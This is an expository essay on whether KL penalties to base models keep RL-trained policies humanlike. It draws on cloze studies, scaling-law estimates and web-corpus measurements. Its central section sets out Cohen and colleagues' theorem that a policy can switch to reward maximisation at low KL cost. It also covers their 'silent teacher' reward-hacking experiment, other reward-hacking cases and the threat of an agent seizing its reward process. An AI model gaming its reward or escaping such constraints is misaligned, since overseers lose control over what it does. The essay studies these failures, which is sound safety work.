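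Kang and colleagues report that base models occasionally give replies that don't belong in the conversation and, over long contexts, lose track of what the simulated person wanted. Base models also reproduce many human errors, such as getting facts wrong or using a mistaken method to solve a problem, but usually less often than people make them. To deal with stray replies, the team had an assistant model choose among several replies from a base model. On MultiWOZ, this raised the score of Mistral's base model from 0.67 to 0.87 but lowered the score of Qwen3-14B's base model from 0.71 to 0.40.

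### The next word

Most contexts occur only once in ordinary text, so we usually see how only one author continued them. A cloze test instead shows many people the same unfinished sentence and asks each for the next word. The share of people who give a word is a direct estimate of the probability that a person would choose it.

*Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024) compared language models with people on 3,085 English sentences with a missing word, each with at least 100 human answers. It tested GPT-2; RoBERTa, which fills in blanks instead of continuing text; and Pythia, a series of base models that differ in size but share training data. The models usually gave people's answers too little probability, often by several orders of magnitude. Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), ranked people's most common answer first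 only 28% of the time. The models also ranked the human answers in a different order from people. Even for the largest Pythia model in the study, with 2.8 billion parameters, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order.

One of the sentences was "He hated bees and feared encountering a". People most often wrote "hive", followed by "swarm". Pythia-2.8B's first choice was "swarm". GPT-2's top five included "black" and "bad", which could start a longer phrase. The people had to finish the sentence with one word, but GPT-2 had no such constraint, so part of the mismatch comes from the task.

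It probably isn't the whole explanation. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used the same sentences with Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Larger models fitted people better, with diminishing returns. The best model assigned a probability of only about 25% to words that 75% of people gave. It still underestimated most answers after the researchers rescaled its probabilities to sum to one over the words people had given. Both studies looked only at the first token of each answer, which can make a model look better than it is because a token such as "car" also begins "carpet".

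Underestimating a common answer only makes the penalty too strict towards a policy that gives it, but the model must then overestimate other answers. Where 75% of people gave one word, the model gives all the other words a combined probability of about 75%, compared with 25% among people, so it overestimates them by a factor of three overall. It could overestimate some of them by far more, and a hundred answers are too few to show which.

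Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, measured the total variation distance between people and models on 2,687 contexts from news, fiction and science writing, with about 40 human answers for each. With so few answers, even identical distributions would look different, so they also compared two halves of the human answers, which were 0.42 apart on average. GPT-2 was 0.64 from people, and BLOOM, a much larger base model, was 0.61. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, was 0.76 from people. Ilia and Aziz estimated that they would have to replace about 60% of GPT-2's predictions with human ones to get distances like those between the two halves. GPT-2 did worst in contexts where people's own answers varied most.

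BLOOM has over a thousand times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 in that study, so size alone brought little improvement. But BLOOM's result comes from 40 samples per context on a quarter of the contexts. Every base model in these cloze studies also dates from 2023 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better.

### Guessing and writing

A person taking a cloze test has to guess how someone else's sentence continues, while a writer usually knows what they want to say. People are poor at this guessing. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which 60 people guessed each token of passages from the web before seeing it. Across 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, a large model from OpenAI, was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every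 participant. Seven people who each made over 500 guesses, which took about five hours, did no better than the average. The gap between people and models shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, so unfamiliar word fragments may explain part of it.

In a second experiment, 54 people judged which of two tokens was more likely to come next. Shlegeris and colleagues used the answers to estimate the quality of people's whole probability distributions. People again did worse than GPT-2, though the researchers think this is partly because it is hard to state calibrated probabilities.

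These results are consistent with models writing like people. A model with b exactly equal to h would also beat people at guessing the next word, because it would assign each word the exact probability that a writer uses it in that context, and no reader knows those probabilities. As Shlegeris and colleagues explain, writing coherent text requires only one reasonable continuation, whereas prediction requires a probability for every possible continuation.

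The same distinction weakens the cloze evidence against base models. Pretraining fits a model to what authors wrote, so a model could match authors perfectly and still disagree with people who are guessing. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) adds that giving a single considered answer may involve different mental processes from the rapid expectations people form while reading. Nair and Oh compared cloze answers and GPT-2 as predictors of reading time, since people read expected words faster. GPT-2 did better on four of six measures, and the other two showed no significant difference. So even when the subject is what people expect, a disagreement between a model and a cloze test is not always the model's error. The mismatch measures error directly if h is what a volunteer types when asked for the next word, but it is indirect evidence at best if h is what authors write.

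### Longer texts

When a model generates text, it predicts from its own earlier output instead of from the corpus, and one strange token can lead to others. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that in GPT-2 and an older kind of network, the next token becomes less predictable as the model writes more.

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested whether larger models solve the problem. A perfect model's own text would have the same average surprise as human text. The researchers had base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, continue the openings of Wikipedia passages, short stories and programming solutions for up to 1,024 tokens. Surprise per token rose over the course of the models' own text, but stayed flat or fell slightly over human text.

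For prose, larger models drifted about as much as smaller ones. Cao and colleagues fitted the mismatch to a power of model size and found an exponent of around −0.05. Even with an exponent of −0.10, reducing the mismatch tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. The mismatch shrank faster for code, with an exponent of around −0.3, so a tenfold reduction would take roughly two thousand times as much data.

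They explain this with a simplified model in which a generator goes off course whenever it writes a token it saw only once in training. Human prose has so many rare words that more data keeps adding new ones, so the chance of writing a token seen only once falls slowly as the data grows. Small error rates matter more in long outputs. If each token has a 0.1% chance of sending the text off course, a thousand-token text has a 63% chance of going off course somewhere.

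Sampling settings can hide the drift. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B write counterparts to 2,000 human texts. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. The human texts averaged 14, and the model's averaged 38 when it sampled from its unmodified probabilities, which is a temperature of 1. The model's average fell to 11 at a temperature of 0.9 and rose to 612 at 1.1. The human average therefore lies between the model's averages at 0.9 and 1, though a few extreme texts can dominate such averages.

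Developers often lower the temperature or exclude unlikely tokens when they generate text, which makes it more coherent and less varied. The KL penalty, however, normally uses the base model's full probabilities. Text generated under these settings can therefore look convincingly human to readers who never see the unlikely tokens that are still part of the reference.

### Adding up the error

Pretraining loss gives a rough total for the base model's errors, provided that one can separate them from the unpredictability of the text. Scaling laws offer a way to do this. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models in 2022 and fitted their final loss with the formula

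L = E + A/N^α + B/T^β,

where N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. As N and T grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. If an infinitely large model with infinite data would match the corpus perfectly, E is the unpredictability of the text itself. The other two terms, the reducible loss, are then the divergence D(corpus||b) per token.

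Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit from 240 data points that they recovered from a published graph. They got different constants, and found that the original team's fitting software had stopped too early. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, the new constants give

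482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/T^0.3658 ≈ 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 0.157 nats per token.

That adds up to about 157 nats over a thousand tokens of human text. The table compares this with the original fit and adds a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens.

| Fit | E (nats per token) | Chinchilla, nats per 1,000 tokens | Hypothetical larger model, nats per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
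| Original, unrounded constants | 1.693 | 227 | 101 |
| Refit | 1.817 | 157 | 61 |

These totals are far above a divergence budget of 10 to 20 nats for the whole output. If a policy wrote exactly as people do, the penalty would measure D(h||b). Taking the corpus as h, a policy trained from Chinchilla would need 157 to 227 nats to write a thousand tokens this way, or about 8 to 23 times the budget. The budget would therefore allow the base model's imperfect version of human writing but rule out a perfect one. Under the refit, a base model would need about 23 trillion parameters and 460 trillion training tokens to bring the total down to 20 nats.

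The numbers are uncertain because any error in E is also multiplied by a thousand. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03 nats, which becomes 30 nats over a thousand tokens. They could read losses from the graph only to within about 0.01 nats, which becomes 10 nats. Using the original paper's rounded constants instead of the precise ones adds about 19 nats to Chinchilla's total. Still, with the loss unchanged, Chinchilla's total would be as low as 20 nats only if E were about 0.14 nats higher than in the refit, a difference of more than four standard errors.

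Later work has not settled the value of E. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the original advice on how to divide computing power between model size and data, but that advice doesn't depend on E, because adding a constant to every loss leaves the best division unchanged. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of uncertainty in such fits, describes the starting values in the standard fitting procedure as "entirely heuristic".

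The estimate also assumes that the formula holds far outside the range of the experiments, which went up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Chinchilla is beyond that range, and the hypothetical model is much further out. If even an infinitely large model of this kind would make some errors, E includes them and the true divergence is higher than the estimate. The formula also measures distance from the corpus, which may include text that people didn't write.

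The total also doesn't show which outputs the model gets wrong. An average of 0.157 nats per token could come from many small errors or a few large ones. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the corpus could be up to 0.28, so a model with a low loss can still make sizeable errors on individual words. Most of the total could come from facts and names that authors knew but the model predicted poorly. Those errors would make b too small on human text, whereas a positive log-ratio gap comes from outputs where b is too large.

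## Can an optimiser exploit what the base model gets wrong?

Reinforcement learning may find the strange outputs that a base model makes too likely, because it searches for outputs that score well and add little divergence. In a paper at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable optimiser can find such outputs even when the base model is an ideal predictor of people. They support this with a theorem about an idealised imitator and an experiment on a real language model.

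The argument starts with situations that the training data don't cover. Because the data don't show what people would do there, an open-minded imitator gives some probability to actions that people would never take. It gives the most to behaviour that is simple to describe, such as "do whatever earns the most reward". An optimiser can therefore adopt this reward-seeking behaviour with little KL divergence from the imitator.

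### Imitation by a Bayesian predictor

A Bayesian imitator starts with many hypotheses about how people act and gives each one a weight. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to the next action, given everything that has happened so far. When a person acts, the imitator multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave that action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

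The theorem concerns an extreme version of this method, Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that make predictions of this kind, and a program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the imitator favours simple explanations. The Kolmogorov complexity K of something is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity.

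Cohen and colleagues model one long history of actions and observations. People take the first k actions, and the designers trust those people at least to avoid the bad outcomes in question. A policy takes all the later actions, and the constraint limits its total divergence from the imitator over those actions, whatever it observes.

### What a switch costs

An example with two hypotheses shows how the exploit works. Suppose an imitator has seen how a team of people answered a million emails, all dated before 2030. Under the "steady" hypothesis, the team sends an empty reply 1% of the time. Under the "switch" hypothesis, the team does the same until the first email dated 2030, then sends only empty replies. The imitator starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the switch.

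The million emails leave these odds unchanged, because both hypotheses gave the same probability to everything the team did. Now an email dated 2030 arrives, and a policy begins to send only empty replies. Each empty reply adds log(1/p) to the policy's divergence from the imitator, where p is the probability the imitator gave that reply.

| Empty reply | Imitator's probability | Added divergence (nats) |
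|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.1% | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 10% | 2.3 |
| 3rd | 91% | 0.09 |
| 4th | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The KL penalty per reply falls quickly because each empty reply is evidence for the switch hypothesis, and by the fourth the imitator assigns that hypothesis a probability close to 1. The total penalty never exceeds ln 1,001, or 6.9 nats, however long the policy continues.

If the real team would have kept its old habits, each empty reply moves the policy another ln 100, or 4.6 nats, away from people. After a hundred emails, the policy is 460 nats from people but less than 7 from the imitator. Yet the imitator is excellent by the standard that pretraining uses, since its forward divergence D(h||b) is at most 0.001 nats over any number of emails.

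### The theorem

For every computable event and every computable behaviour, including reward maximisation, an imitator that gives weight to every program gives some weight to the hypothesis that the demonstrator switches to that behaviour after that event. Theorem 1 gives an upper limit on the KL penalty for making that switch.

Let E be an event that has never happened before and happens now. An event can be any computable property of the history. One of the examples in the paper is that the next action will probably result in an email to the White House. Let U be the function that scores a history, such as the sum of its rewards, and let ξ be the probability that the imitator gave to the whole history so far. Choose any target v below the highest expected score that a policy could reach, according to the imitator's own model of the world. Then some policy has an expected score above v,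 and its divergence from the imitator is less than

(K(E) + K(U) + K(v·ξ) + d) · ln 2 nats.

The constant d covers the fixed parts of a program: a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The published bound is looser because it divides by log 2 where this formula multiplies by it, but the proof supports the tighter version.

The proof begins with a program that searches through policies until it finds one whose expected score exceeds v. For each program s in the imitator's collection, Cohen and colleagues then build a modified program s′, which runs s until E happens, then runs the search and acts on the result. The additions make s′ at most Δ bits longer than s, where Δ is the sum in brackets above, so s′ starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of s.

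Until E happens, s and s′ make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. Summing over all programs shows that the modified ones hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the total weight when E occurs. They all predict that the next actions will come from the reward-maximising policy, so the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that this policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's is therefore at most Δ · ln 2, and so is its average under the policy, which is the KL divergence.

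The limit holds for every sequence, not only on average, so a stricter kind of constraint wouldn't exclude the reward-maximising policy either. For example, a quantilizer's cap of 1/q allows the policy if q is 2^−Δ or smaller.

The term K(v·ξ) is needed because the search can only approximate expected scores from below and so requires a stopping point. The term can be kept small because v can be any target, so it can be chosen to make the product a round number. This works even though the probability of a long history is an extremely small number with many digits. Suppose the history has a total surprise of a trillion bits. Rounding the product down to a power of two loses at most half the achievable score, and writing the exponent takes about 40 bits plus a little to mark where it ends. Ten more bits of precision reduce the loss to roughly a tenth of a percent.

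The bound doesn't depend on how long the policy acts after the switch, or on what people did in the training data. The policy can also wait for a simple new event before switching. Divergence adds up over time, so copying the imitator exactly until then uses none of the policy's budget.

Cohen and colleagues base their claim that maximising reward is dangerous on earlier work and on the assumption that an agent acting in the real world could get the most reward by taking control of the process that supplies it. The theorem itself doesn't show this danger. If near-maximal reward were harmless, the switch would be too.

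Total variation distance would not solve the problem either, although it obeys the triangle inequality. Moving 10% of the probability to an action adds the same distance whether people take that action often or never. A second theorem in the paper shows that, under a limit on total variation, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. A finite KL divergence from such a reference would at least keep the probability of actions those people never take at zero.

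### Why more data hardly helps

More training data improves the imitator's predictions in familiar situations, but that does not make a larger divergence budget safe. In the theorem, more data matters only by using up simple events. Once something has happened, it can no longer trigger the switch, and the simplest event that remains may take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you in the past month with the simplest new thing in the second month of your life.

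The effect is extremely slow. According to Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm and the logarithm of the logarithm. The proof uses reaching time step T as the event, which is new when it happens and about as complex as the number T. Some huge numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple one still to come.

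No system will ever reach step 10¹⁰⁰, so the proposition is weaker in practice than it sounds. But the policy doesn't need to wait for a round number, because a program can specify any number T in about log₂ T + 2 log₂ log₂ T bits, plus a constant. That is about 40 bits around the billionth step and about 50 bits, or 35 nats, around the trillionth. A thousand times as much data therefore adds only about 7.5 nats to the length of the program that specifies T.

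Language models' inputs contain simple novelties, such as a date later than any in the corpus or the name of a new product, even though the models don't count how many steps they have taken. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of data collection.

### The silent teacher

To test whether simple behaviour also incurs only a small KL penalty with a real base model, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model from Mistral, generated the student's lines and also served as the reference model for the teacher. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive it sounded from 0 to 1, and that score was the policy's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. Cheerful students are a plausible sign of good teaching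 as long as the teacher behaves normally, but few people would want a teacher to maximise cheerfulness above all else.

The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty of β per nat of divergence, but struggled to find a value that worked. Once the policy had found a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too small to matter. When they raised β enough to prevent this, the policy never learned anything. A one-off penalty for switching strategy would help explain the problem, because the policy incurs it once while the extra reward keeps accumulating. If a switch adds 15 nats of divergence at β = 1 and then earns an extra 0.03 per token, the extra reward offsets the penalty after 500 tokens.

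They therefore built a hard limit on divergence from the base model into the policy. At each token, the policy chose what fraction of its remaining budget to use, and the code mixed the policy's preferred distribution with the base model's until the divergence matched that amount. Training lasted 6 million steps, and the total budget rose gradually from zero during the first half. Three runs had a final budget of 20 nats. Four had a budget of 10, but the researchers discarded one because it earned much less reward than the others.

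With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, and the classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. Silence probably increased the total reward because the rewards for all student replies were added together, and short exchanges leave room for more replies. If a warm exchange took 50 tokens and gave a reward of 1, while a silent one took 10 tokens and gave 0.5, silence would yield two and a half times as much reward per token. The policy also saved tokens by changing the transcript from double to single spacing.

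For both changes, as in the email example, most of the divergence came from the first few replies, and after that the base model itself predicted that the silence would continue. A divergence limit of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing or for reliably empty replies, but the policy still used nearly all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compare pairs of transcripts.

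| Pair | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat policies | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat policies | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat policies | 10-nat policies, 82.3% | 10-nat policies, 85.7% |

The 95% confidence intervals are 2 to 5 percentage points either way, which implies roughly 300 pairs for each comparison. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the teacher to be worse and simpler as the budget grew. It was a weak model even in 2024, and it had to interpret "better" largely for itself. But the main finding doesn't depend on its judgements, because the silence is obvious in the transcripts and the divergence is calculated from the two models' probabilities.

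The small number of runs and the single scenario are more serious limits. Discarding the run that earned little reward was reasonable for a study of what a good optimiser can do within the budget, but the results therefore don't show how often ordinary training finds the exploit. The student was also simulated by the same base model, sampled at a temperature of 0.05, so it nearly always gave the most likely reply. A real student facing a silent teacher might ask what was wrong, or leave. The policy could exploit the base model both as the reference, which soon predicted silence from the teacher, and as the simulated student, which fell silent too.

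### Total and per-token budgets

Developers often describe divergence as an average per token, but a lower average does not necessarily mean more normal behaviour. Cohen and colleagues tested this by training the policies for another 3 million steps on episodes of 512 tokens, with the same total budgets. This halved the average divergence per token. The 10-nat policies gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat policies gave them more often.

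This happens because the policy adds to the KL divergence only once, when it enters the silent pattern. In a longer episode, entering the pattern adds the same amount, and the policy then spends a larger share of the conversation in it. Doubling the length to halve the average divergence therefore gives no protection against this kind of change.

A per-token limit also permits more total divergence as outputs get longer. The budgets in the experiment were about 0.04 and 0.08 nats per token in the shorter episodes. At the per-token rates that Ziegler and colleagues allowed, a 256-token episode would have a total budget of about 64 to 107 nats, several times what the teacher needed to fall silent. With a limit of 0.01 nats per token, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens could diverge by 1,000 nats in total, with nearly all of that divergence in a few decisions. Cohen and colleagues recommend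 that developers consider the total divergence.

### Was the teacher further from people than from the model?

The experiment measured the policy's divergence from Mixtral but not from people. A policy within 10 nats of a reference can make an event certain only if the reference produces it at least once in about 22,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". They conclude that the policy was probably more than 10 nats from the process that generated the data, although it was at most 10 nats from the base model.

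The conclusion follows if the policy is nearly always silent, but the 10-nat policies were only moderately successful at falling silent. If a policy produces an event 90% of the time, the minimum divergence exceeds 10 nats only if the event's probability in the data is below about 1 in 96,000. If the policy produces it half the time, that probability must be below about 1 in 1.9 billion. The 20-nat policies were silent more reliably, but the event would have to be rarer than about 1 in 485 million to show that they were more than 20 nats from people.

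Such frequencies are believable for real teachers, but nobody counted them. The corpus may also differ from real classrooms here, because worksheets and script templates sometimes print speakers' names followed by blank space, and software that extracts text from web pages can drop the speech but keep the names. If Mixtral's training data included enough pages like these, the probability it gives to silence would accurately reflect the corpus, and the mistake would be treating the corpus as a record of how people talk. The policy would still be far from any human teacher, so the argument is stronger as a claim about people than as a claim about the data.

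### Does the theorem apply to real networks?

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, since it requires weighing every possible program, which no computer can do. They defend it as a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that a problem that arises in this model could also arise as machine learning becomes more careful. They also cite OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. A later paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), refers to further work on this simplicity bias in large networks.

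Besides a general bias towards simplicity, the theorem requires the imitator to give a fair share of weight to hypotheses in which people act normally until some new event and then behave like perfect optimisers. A trained network has learned a great deal about how people react to new things, so it may give such a change far less weight than 2^−Δ. It also does limited computation for each token, so it can't run a long search within a prediction.

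A KL budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, or fewer than four characters of ordinary program text. It is hard to see how the event, the reward function, the search procedure and Bayes' rule could all fit into that, except in a programming language designed for the purpose. If the description takes 1,000 bits, the theorem guarantees only that the KL divergence is less than 693 nats, so it doesn't show that a strict lifetime budget of 20 nats would fail. However, an agent allowed 0.01 nats per token would accumulate 693 nats after about 69,000 tokens. The actual divergence needed may also be much lower than the theorem's upper bound, as it was for the silent teacher, but the theorem doesn't identify when.

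Another objection is that the reward has to generalise too. A situation familiar enough for an agent to predict which actions will earn reward may also be familiar enough for the imitator to predict what people would normally do. This seems right for many everyday tasks, but goals often carry over to new situations better than habits do. A person can recognise a win at chess or a cure for malaria without being able to predict, or even follow, the steps that lead to it. In such cases an agent may know how to earn the reward while the imitator is unsure how a person would act.

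The experiment doesn't settle these questions because, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out the theorem's central link between optimal and simple behaviour. Silence was probably the best strategy for their reward, but it would have been simple whatever the reward was. The experiment also didn't include an unprecedented event of the kind that triggers the switch in the proof, since a teacher talking to a student is a familiar scene. It does show that maintaining a simple, unwanted pattern can incur little KL penalty under a base model, and that reinforcement learning can find such a pattern.

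Whether optimal behaviour is simple depends partly on whether "simple" means that a short program can produce it or that a network can easily predict it. A chess program can be short, because the rules and a search procedure take little space, but a network that has learned the surface patterns of human games might assign many of its moves very low probability, and each of those moves would add to the KL penalty. Silence is simple in both senses. The evidence from Mixtral therefore extends more readily to repetition, templates and empty answers than to long and clever plans.

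Other researchers have found some exploits of this simple form. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that settled on fixed, high-scoring templates regardless of the input. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the model sometimes left its reasoning section empty and gave only an answer. When the researchers added a reward for length, some outputs contained extra empty sections instead of more reasoning. These cases suggest that crude rewards often have simple optima. A better reward might remove the easy exploits and leave only complicated ones, which could require far more divergence from the base model.

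The silent teacher also resembles an adversarial image, a picture altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In both cases, an optimiser finds a small measured change that has a large effect. Some defences for images compare pictures at several scales, so one could compare summaries of the policy's outputs with summaries of the reference model's. However, the KL divergence between two sets of summaries is never larger than the divergence between the full texts. If the reference is the same base model and the limit is the same, the summaries will stay within it whenever the full texts do. The check would help only with a tighter limit, or with a reference that predicts summaries of human behaviour more accurately than the base model predicts full texts.

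### Later evidence and a use for the same idea

Later experiments also show that a KL penalty can fail to prevent exploitation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports on policies trained on a fairly weak judge model's scores, with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and with no penalty. According to a stronger judge, the policies exploited the weak one in a similar way at every setting. The penalties may have been too weak, or the reference may have made the exploits too likely, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

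The penalty can also preserve the base model's errors when training would otherwise have reduced them. Suppose an automatic checker accepts some wrong answers as well as right ones. All accepted answers earn the same reward, so the optimal penalised policy keeps the base model's proportions of right and wrong among them. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training with little penalty favoured the right answers, and raising β to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. When training favours the wrong answers instead, this pull towards the base model helps.

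Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers who want to restrain an optimiser shouldn't aim for an ideal Bayesian imitator as the reference. They suggest an imitator like the one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which is designed to ask for help when it is uncertain. Ebtekar and Cohen use neither imitation nor a KL penalty. Their agent is a Bayesian reward maximiser whose world model allows for a very large negative reward, −L, although the true rewards are always between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue as long as nothing unusual happens.

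When a simple new event occurs, the agent can't rule out that the rules have changed, for the same reason that the Bayesian imitator can't rule out a switch in people's behaviour. Here that uncertainty makes the agent cautious. If L is 1,999, a 0.1% chance of a permanent reward of −L lowers the agent's expected value from the maximum of 1 to −1. At that point, it hands control to a mentor, which can be a person or a trusted AI policy. It also lets mentors act at random times, less and less often, to learn from what they do.

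Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to perform about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. They also prove that its optimising part brings about a sufficiently simple event only after a mentor has done so. Like Theorem 1, these results concern an agent that no computer can run exactly, and the safety result is only as good as the mentors. A larger L makes the agent more cautious but weakens the guarantee on how quickly it catches up with its mentors, because that bound grows with the cube of L.

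## How much of the training text was not written by people?

Pretraining fits a base model to its corpus, and people wrote only part of that corpus. Even a model that predicted the corpus perfectly would differ from people, because it would also predict the machine-written part. The machine-written text includes text that software used to fill web pages long before chatbots existed, AI text that people publish online, and text that developers generate specifically for training.

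### Machine text from before chatbots

Even a corpus that ends before 2022 wasn't written entirely by people, because software can produce text without a large language model. Online shops build product pages by inserting names and prices into a template, servers publish logs, weather sites turn measurements into sentences, and patent databases include machine translations of foreign filings.

One developer's cleaning pipeline gives some idea of how much repetitive text a raw crawl contains. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's technical report on its reasoning model of that name, describes a pipeline that started with about 1.2 trillion web pages. Filters for policy violations, adult content and blocked sites, among other things, left 794 billion. Removing exact copies left 423 billion, and removing near-copies left about 190 billion. The developers also compared pages using only their most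 frequent tokens, which exposes large families of pages built from one template, such as calculator sites full of arithmetic tables.

These counts don't measure machine authorship. Many duplicates are human articles that several sites republished, and a page generated from a template is still machine text after its duplicates are removed. But a model trained on the raw crawl would learn how often software repeats a text as well as how often people write it.

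Code repositories also contain text that people didn't write. Microsoft's pipeline removes folders that programming tools fill automatically, source files that other programs generate, and files whose mix of characters suggests a data dump. These filters matter more than they once did because code makes up 54.6% of this model's pretraining tokens.

### AI text on the web

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains in 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes regular archives of the web. The share was near zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

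AI detectors make many mistakes, so the team had to correct for them. Open Pangram, a classifier built on a small Llama model, scored every page. Binoculars, which scores a text by how predictable it is to two related language models, was used only on pages with some English. To measure false alarms, the team ran the detectors on 30 snapshots from before 2022 and counted any flags as errors. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the older English-only pages and 28.5% of those in English and another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that templates caused them. The team also gave 20,100 of the older pages to a commercial detector, which flagged only two, neither of them among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

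To measure how much AI text the detectors miss, the researchers tested them on text of known origin. Open Pangram detected about 73% of fully AI-generated English text but only 36% of AI text in other languages.

A simplified version of the correction needs only these two error rates. Let s be the share of AI pages that a detector catches, a the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, and θ the true share of AI pages. The detector then flags a share f = θ·s + (1 − θ)·a, which gives

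θ = (f − a)/(s − a).

If a detector with s = 0.725 and a = 0.045 flags 27% of pages, the true share of AI pages is about 33%. Visokay and colleagues estimate the error rates and this share together for different kinds of page, then weight each kind by how common it is in the crawl.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
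| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most central sites in the web's link network | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

Small businesses, local organisations and personal sites make up most of the two least central groups, which account for about 79% of the increase since December 2021. A corpus drawn mainly from universities and governments would therefore contain much less AI text than a random sample of the web. The estimate also leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, pages behind logins and much of social media.

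The published 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow. A rise in flags after 2022 could mean more AI text or AI text that was easier to detect, and the web data alone can't separate the two. The researchers therefore had to assume that the detectors' sensitivity stayed close to its benchmark value. In the worked example, if the detector caught 90% of AI text instead of 72.5%, the true share would be 26% instead of 33%. Binoculars adds little independent evidence because, according to the fitted model, it did hardly better than chance on these web pages. In the other direction, the two detectors tend to miss the same AI texts, which makes the model underestimate the total.

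Developers filter web pages before training on them, so the share of AI-written text left after filtering matters more than the share in the crawl. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) examines two public collections of filtered web text, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, leaving out the part of Nemotron-CC that its developers had generated. The average probability of AI authorship that a detector assigned to the text was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then rose sharply. The frequency of four expressions associated with chatbots, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", also rose sharply.

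The filters evidently didn't keep AI text out. The average educational score of FineWeb-Edu's pages hardly changed over the years, so it gives little sign of anything new getting through. Thomas and colleagues didn't correct for the detector's errors, so their result is better evidence of the trend in AI text than of its level. Web documents had also been growing longer and easier to compress since 2013, and AI text can't explain changes that began so early.

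### Text that developers add on purpose

Developers also add machine-written text to the corpus deliberately. They often have a language model rephrase web pages, for example as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two trillion tokens were rephrased this way for Nemotron-CC, and that several recent models were trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens.

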